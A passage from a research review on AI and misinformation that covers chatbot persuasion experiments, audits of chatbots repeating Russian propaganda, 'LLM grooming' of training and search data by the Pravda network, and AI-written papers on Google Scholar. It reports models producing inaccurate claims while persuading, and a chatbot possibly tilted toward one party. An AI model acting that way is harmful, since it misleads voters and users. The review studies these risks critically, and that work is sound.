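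Conversation added about seven or eight times as much persuasion as personal data did. Some participants read a 200-word message instead of chatting. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further than reading its message, and talking to GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) further.

These figures strongly support the commentary's scepticism about microtargeting, but tailoring and conversation are less distinct than they suggest. A model can answer the doubts people reveal as they talk, even if it started with no information about them. The 0.43 points measure what a model gains from having a file on the user, in addition to whatever it learns by talking. The commentary's doubts about the value of such files were well founded, but its argument left out the persuasive power of conversation, which turned out to be the larger effect.

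*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), however, reported that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their own result contradicts recent smaller studies. A difference of three points is easy to miss without a large sample.

### Why the chatbots persuaded people

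Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to use one of eight approaches. The most successful, offering plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective. Across the approaches, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

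Many of the extra claims were false. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

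The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of producing many claims quickly. Listeners may still have believed them, but the experiments did not measure this.

The same ability can also weaken false beliefs. Simon and Altay cite work by Costello and colleagues in which talking to a language model reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. The HKS Misinformation Review has also published a trial of a "street epistemologist" chatbot that used conversation to weaken conspiracy beliefs.

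In a companion *Nature* study on actual elections, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had participants talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a pro-Harris or pro-Trump model, and their preferences moved 2 to 3 points out of 100 towards its candidate, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Among likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model, the shift was 3.9 points after about six minutes, which Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, put at roughly four times the average effect of a traditional political advert. Vargiu and Nai also report effects that reached double digits in a Massachusetts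 experiment on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

A Trump supporter can warm to Harris by four points out of 100 and still vote for Trump, so a shift in preference does not necessarily change a vote. The American models also tailored their arguments to participants' stated preferences, so the main result combines the effects of tailoring and conversation.

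### Persuading people who must first be reached

In both projects, the researchers recruited the audience. Nature Asia (2025) notes that Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues paid theirs a fixed fee and required only two turns of conversation, yet people stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. This suggests that people don't mind talking politics with a chatbot, at least when they have already signed up for a survey. The researchers call the difficulty of getting people into such conversations a critical bottleneck. The commentary had raised the same objection two years earlier.

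A message's overall effect depends heavily on how many people it reaches. If a campaign's chatbot moves everyone who uses it by 10 points, but only one voter in a hundred uses it, the average shift across the electorate is 0.1 points. An advert that moves people by half a point and reaches half the electorate produces an average shift of 0.25 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect in their study remained after a month. If the campaign chatbot's effect faded as much, its average shift would fall to about 0.04 points.

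Field research gives further reason for caution. Simon and Altay describe an experiment in which a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, with minimal impact. They also cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who concluded that traditional campaigning is still much easier to scale up than persuasion by language models. However, adverts can't reply to voters as chatbots can, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

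Reaching an audience is also much harder for some actors than for others. A foreign propagandist has to find people and get them talking, whereas the company behind a popular chatbot already has its users' attention. Simon and Altay accept that they cannot rule out such a company tilting its chatbot's answers towards one party, though they expect that all but the subtlest attempts would be noticed and provoke a backlash. This defence is weaker than the one they offer against outsiders, because it depends on somebody detecting the bias.

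### "Don't Panic (Yet)" and the 2024 elections

In their July 2025 essay, Simon and Altay keep the core argument of the 2023 commentary, that demand and attention limit what misinformation can do and that mass persuasion is difficult. But they write that "it is clear that [large language models] are persuasive", and they discuss relationships between people and chatbots, which the commentary covered only in a footnote.

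Simon and Altay's main argument here is an analogy with couples. Romantic partners are very close, yet there is little evidence that they persuade each other to change their political views. Mostly, people choose partners who already agree with them. Simon and Altay therefore ask why a chatbot would do better than a spouse. The analogy helps counter the idea that affection alone makes people easy to persuade. But Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots persuaded people in minutes by giving them a lot of information, without any relationship, so a chatbot may not need an emotional bond with someone to change their mind.

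The essay also reviews the 2024 elections. In India, researchers found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during that year's elections. American campaign teams mostly used AI for routine tasks such as drafting emails. IPIE (2025), by contrast, reported that campaigns around the world were widely adopting generative AI. Both findings can be true, since many campaigns can use AI while it produces only a small share of what voters see.

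Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left traces in the polls or turnout. This is a good reason to reject the most dramatic predictions, and they accept that subtler effects remain possible. The 2024 record provides less evidence about conversational persuasion, which few campaigns seem to have tried. A count of viral posts would also miss anything a chatbot told a voter in private.

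The experiments in *Nature* and *Science* are the most serious challenge to the essay. Simon and Altay suggested that language models may persuade best when the evidence is on their side, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. Simon and Altay also thought AI companies were unlikely to let political actors target users through their systems. But Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely available model and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could use a system like that without an AI company's permission, but would still have to find people willing to talk to it.

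## False information from chatbots and in AI-written papers

The fourth worry is that people who use chatbots with no intent to deceive will get wrong answers and believe them. *Misinformation reloaded* set this worry aside because the tools were changing quickly (GPT-4 already avoided many of the mistakes of GPT-2 and GPT-3) and because it saw no clear way for such errors to cause wider harm. The paper predicted that publishers would keep most AI errors out of the news, provided they controlled how their staff used the technology.

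Rapid change is a good reason not to rely on an old error rate, but it doesn't mean the errors will disappear. The argument about spread, in which an error is dangerous mainly when one person passes it on to others, as on social media, has a bigger gap. A popular chatbot could mislead a million people in separate conversations even if none of them told anyone else. For that to happen, the chatbot has to produce false output, and people have to see it and believe it. Most later research has measured only the output.

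### What counts as a hallucination

Shao's (2025) commentary, *New sources of inaccuracy*, defines AI hallucinations as outputs that seem plausible but contain fabricated or inaccurate information. Shao argues that these differ from human mistakes and lies because a language model, which produces text by predicting the next likely word, has no beliefs and no intention to deceive.

Shao's framework separates the supply of hallucinations from the demand for them. On the supply side, training data may have gaps, the training process is opaque, and the final checks may miss subtle errors. A falsehood reaches the user when these weaknesses line up, like the holes in slices of Swiss cheese. On the demand side, a fluent and confident tone may lead people to trust the answer, though Shao calls this effect speculative and wants researchers to test it. A false answer can do harm even if the user never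 shares it. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the dispute ended in a legal ruling against the airline.

The definition covers two different failures, inventing false claims and repeating those made by people. Shao opens with an example of repetition, a Google search summary from February 2025 that presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. To invent less, a model has to get better at detecting when it lacks information, and a model that searches the web also has to judge its sources. The journal's chatbot audits mostly test for repetition, because their questions are based on falsehoods that people had already spread on purpose.

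### One question, several answers

For *Stochastic lies*, Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024) asked Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat 28 questions about common Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine in October 2023. Four people each asked every chatbot all the questions, starting a new chat each time, which produced 336 answers. Three of the researchers had agreed on the correct answers.

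Bard's answers fully matched the experts' in 73% of cases, Perplexity's in 64% and Bing Chat's in 56%. Some of the remaining answers were partly correct, and in a few cases the chatbot did not respond. All three chatbots rejected the claims that Nazis rule Ukraine and that Ukraine made up the Bucha massacre. They often erred on the number of Russian soldiers killed, giving figures from 34,000 to 300,000. The researchers accepted figures from 120,000 to 240,000, based on Western media and Ukrainian officials, so some of the measured error reflects disagreement over the true number.

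The answers also varied by chance. Two runs of Perplexity differed on only 3% of the questions, but two runs of Bing Chat differed on 53%. Bard denied that Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas in one run and called it a realistic possibility in another, so two people asking the same question on the same day could get opposite answers. The researchers think the main cause is the randomness that developers build in to make replies less repetitive.

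Kremlin-affiliated sources made up less than 1% of Perplexity's references. The researchers suggest that a model may repeat a false claim from a reputable article that debunks it, but leave out the debunking. If so, counting links to propaganda sites is a poor way to estimate how many answers are false.

These figures are out of date, because Google has replaced Bard with Gemini and Bing Chat has become Copilot. When some of the same researchers tested four newer chatbots in April 2025, three of them changed their verdict on a false claim in only 3% to 4% of repeated questions, and Gemini did so in 17%. The questions were different, so better models may explain only part of the improvement.

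### Planted claims or data voids?

The April 2025 test was a response to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard had reported in March that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network a third of the time. The network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in tens of thousands of articles a week. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) makes NewsGuard's case that the network publishes for AI models and search engines rather than for human readers. This tactic is known as LLM grooming, after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

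One of Sadeghi's examples is Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 pilot who never existed. Russian state media claimed he had died in a Russian strike on Ukraine in January 2025. Before that, the name was associated only with an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to the United States, so a search for it found little except the false story. Several chatbots repeated the story as fact.

*LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested the grooming theory with 13 yes-or-no questions. Five came from NewsGuard's report. Three were general, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five matched obscure Pravda stories, such as one about the Pentagon supervising 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, collecting 416 answers.

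Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. None of the links came in reply to a general question. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions. They conclude that chatbots cite Pravda on topics with few reliable sources, known as data voids.

The 416 answers are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Thirteen questions and four chatbots make 52 pairings, and just five of them produced all 34 links. Copilot, for example, cited Pravda all eight times it answered a question about NATO facilities in Odesa. Repeating a question shows how stable a chatbot's answer is but adds little evidence about other questions.

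Data voids also explain the links better than they explain the false answers. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support. By the reported percentages, Gemini gave 14 of the 21, and it never linked to Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out hallucination, though they saw no invented web addresses and several chatbots made the same mistakes.

The two explanations are also compatible. Sadeghi uses the term "data void" too, and argues that propagandists fill the voids deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda does not seem to target voids, because it copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes on everything will fill some voids even without targeting them.

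The dispute matters most for choosing a remedy. If the falsehoods came from one network, AI companies could block it. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian falsehoods from other sites. This favours Alyukov and colleagues' preferred remedy of increasing the amount of reliable reporting on neglected topics.

### How the questions change the result

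The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions in five languages. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports the 300 answers. The institute deliberately varied the wording of the questions. A neutral question was about the main obstacles to peace, and a biased one was about why Ukraine was refusing to end the war. In the "malicious" questions, the user claimed to be a journalist and demanded material to support a predetermined conclusion, such as sources on Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks.

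| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims spread by the Pravda network | False claim repeated | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | General and obscure yes-or-no questions | False claim supported | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | The same | Link to a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Neutral | Russian state-attributed source cited | 11% |
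| Maristany de las Casas | Biased | The same | 18% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Malicious | The same | 24% |

The citation rate in the institute's audit was more than twice as high for malicious questions as for neutral ones, although the chatbots, topics and languages were the same. This is good evidence that an auditor's choice of questions can raise or lower the result. A citation also does not make an answer false, and someone who asks about obstacles to peace may need to read the Russian government's position. Only two links in the audit came from the Pravda network.

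When Alyukov and colleagues counted every Russian state-controlled outlet, not just Pravda, their total rose to only 38 answers, or 9%, close to the institute's 11% for neutral questions. The two audits' results are therefore much closer than their headline figures, though the audits used different chatbots and languages.

The questions NewsGuard asked probably don't explain all of its 33% figure. Sadeghi writes that the company's testers imitate real users, such as a voter or a worried parent. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard published neither its full list of prompts nor its scoring rules, and that it used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also object that it grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard also sells AI companies a product for filtering out false claims, so it has a commercial interest in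 the problem.

An ordinary user's chance of getting a false answer also depends on what they ask, so none of these rates measures it. If one question in a thousand touched on a claim of this kind and chatbots repeated the claim a third of the time, users would get one such falsehood in every 3,000 answers. To calculate the real figure, researchers would need AI companies' data on what people ask, which Alyukov and colleagues urge the companies to release.

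Comparisons over time have a similar problem. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. But The Decoder reports that the same chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the questions they did answer, the false share rose much less, from about 26% to 35%. Users still received more false answers in 2025, whereas the refusals in 2024 had not misled them. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for 11 chatbots at just over 28% in January 2026, using ten current claims.

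### Do models favour their home countries?

A government could also influence chatbots through the companies and media under its control. In *Do language models favor their home countries*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had four models rate six world leaders on a five-point scale in March 2025. China's DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the American and French models did, but did not rate him above Western leaders overall. France's Mistral did not rate Emmanuel Macron higher than the other models did. DeepSeek rated Xi and China higher when the questions were in Chinese.

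The researchers then gave DeepSeek and GPT-4o a favourability rating to adopt towards a leader and asked how much they agreed with false statements. The higher the rating, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Vladimir Putin rides bears. Their agreement with hostile falsehoods changed less, especially in GPT-4o. Chang and colleagues infer that safety restrictions catch attacks on leaders better than flattery.

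This experiment can't show that a model's own leanings make it mislead users, because a model that has just been told to admire Putin may agree with praise of him simply because it is following the instruction. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that research had not directly measured whether talking to language models increases people's belief in misinformation. The large persuasion experiments did not measure this either.

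Home bias may also depend on the subject. Loaiza (2025) reports that six models underestimated press freedom around the world, but that five of them rated their home countries more favourably than this pattern would predict. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time.

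State control of the media can also affect what Western models produce. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses a *Nature* study, which found that models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. A government that dominates what people publish in its language can thus shape the training data without planting anything on foreign websites.

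### Chatbots against search engines in 2026

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with search engines, which the earlier audits did not do. The American broadcaster ran the experiment with NewsGuard in July 2026. They wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 recent falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran, then put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and to four search engines.

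The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. The other quarter of their answers included muddled responses as well as complete failures. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which never published it, and mentioned no doubts until the sixth paragraph.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only cases in which nothing challenged the falsehood. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the claim uncritically. By this standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. Both cited state-linked media at similar rates. People who switch from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore be less exposed to such claims.

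The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. They may matter more for exposure than chatbots do, because people see them without choosing to use a chatbot. Google's summary, which users cannot turn off, appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the falsehoods. Bing's summaries appeared less than half the time and usually failed to debunk the falsehoods. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use, which is a fair criticism of almost every audit of this kind.

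Chatbots make other errors when asked broader questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections from four major chatbots contained at least one factual error. NPR checked only the main point of each answer, so a chatbot could pass its test and still get a detail wrong. Neither study observed real users or asked anyone what they believed afterwards.

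### AI-written papers on Google Scholar

A wrong answer in a private chat spreads only if somebody reuses it. Sadeghi reports that Russian and Chinese state media have cited chatbot answers to support unfounded claims, but they are not the well-intentioned users the commentary discussed. Academic papers are a more ordinary way for such errors to spread, since they stay online and other people cite them.

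In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider and colleagues (2024) searched the free academic search engine for two phrases that ChatGPT often produced: "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data". They read the 227 papers they retrieved to see whether the authors had acknowledged using AI. They judged 139 questionable, with undeclared and possibly deceptive use of AI.

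Of these papers, 89 were in journals outside the main academic indexes, 19 were in indexed journals, 19 were student papers and 12 were working papers. Computing accounted for 32, the environment for 27 and health for 20. The researchers group these three subjects together as relevant to policy and open to manipulation, and together they make up 57% of the sample. Without computing, the share falls to 34%. The researchers don't compare the sample with Google Scholar as a whole, so neither figure is evidence that AI-written papers are especially common in sensitive fields.

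Many of the papers had spread beyond where they first appeared. The 20 health papers were found at 46 web addresses and the 27 environmental ones at 56, including copies on the academic network ResearchGate. A journal that retracts a paper cannot remove these copies. Google Scholar lists such papers alongside reputable research and offers no filter for peer review. Haider and colleagues fear "evidence hacking", in which someone floods the record with scientific-looking papers to influence a public debate, but they do not show that anyone has done this.

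The search could find only papers that still contained a chatbot's stock phrases, so 139 is a minimum, not an estimate of the total. An undeclared chatbot passage also doesn't prove that a paper's findings are false, since an author may have used ChatGPT to write up real results. The study counted papers that people could find but didn't measure how many people read or believed them.

Chatbots also invent references, and how often they do so depends heavily on the subject. Shao cites a 2025 test in which only 0.6% of the academic references ChatGPT supplied were invented, far fewer than in earlier studies. That test used scientific topics with a broad consensus, where reliable sources are plentiful.
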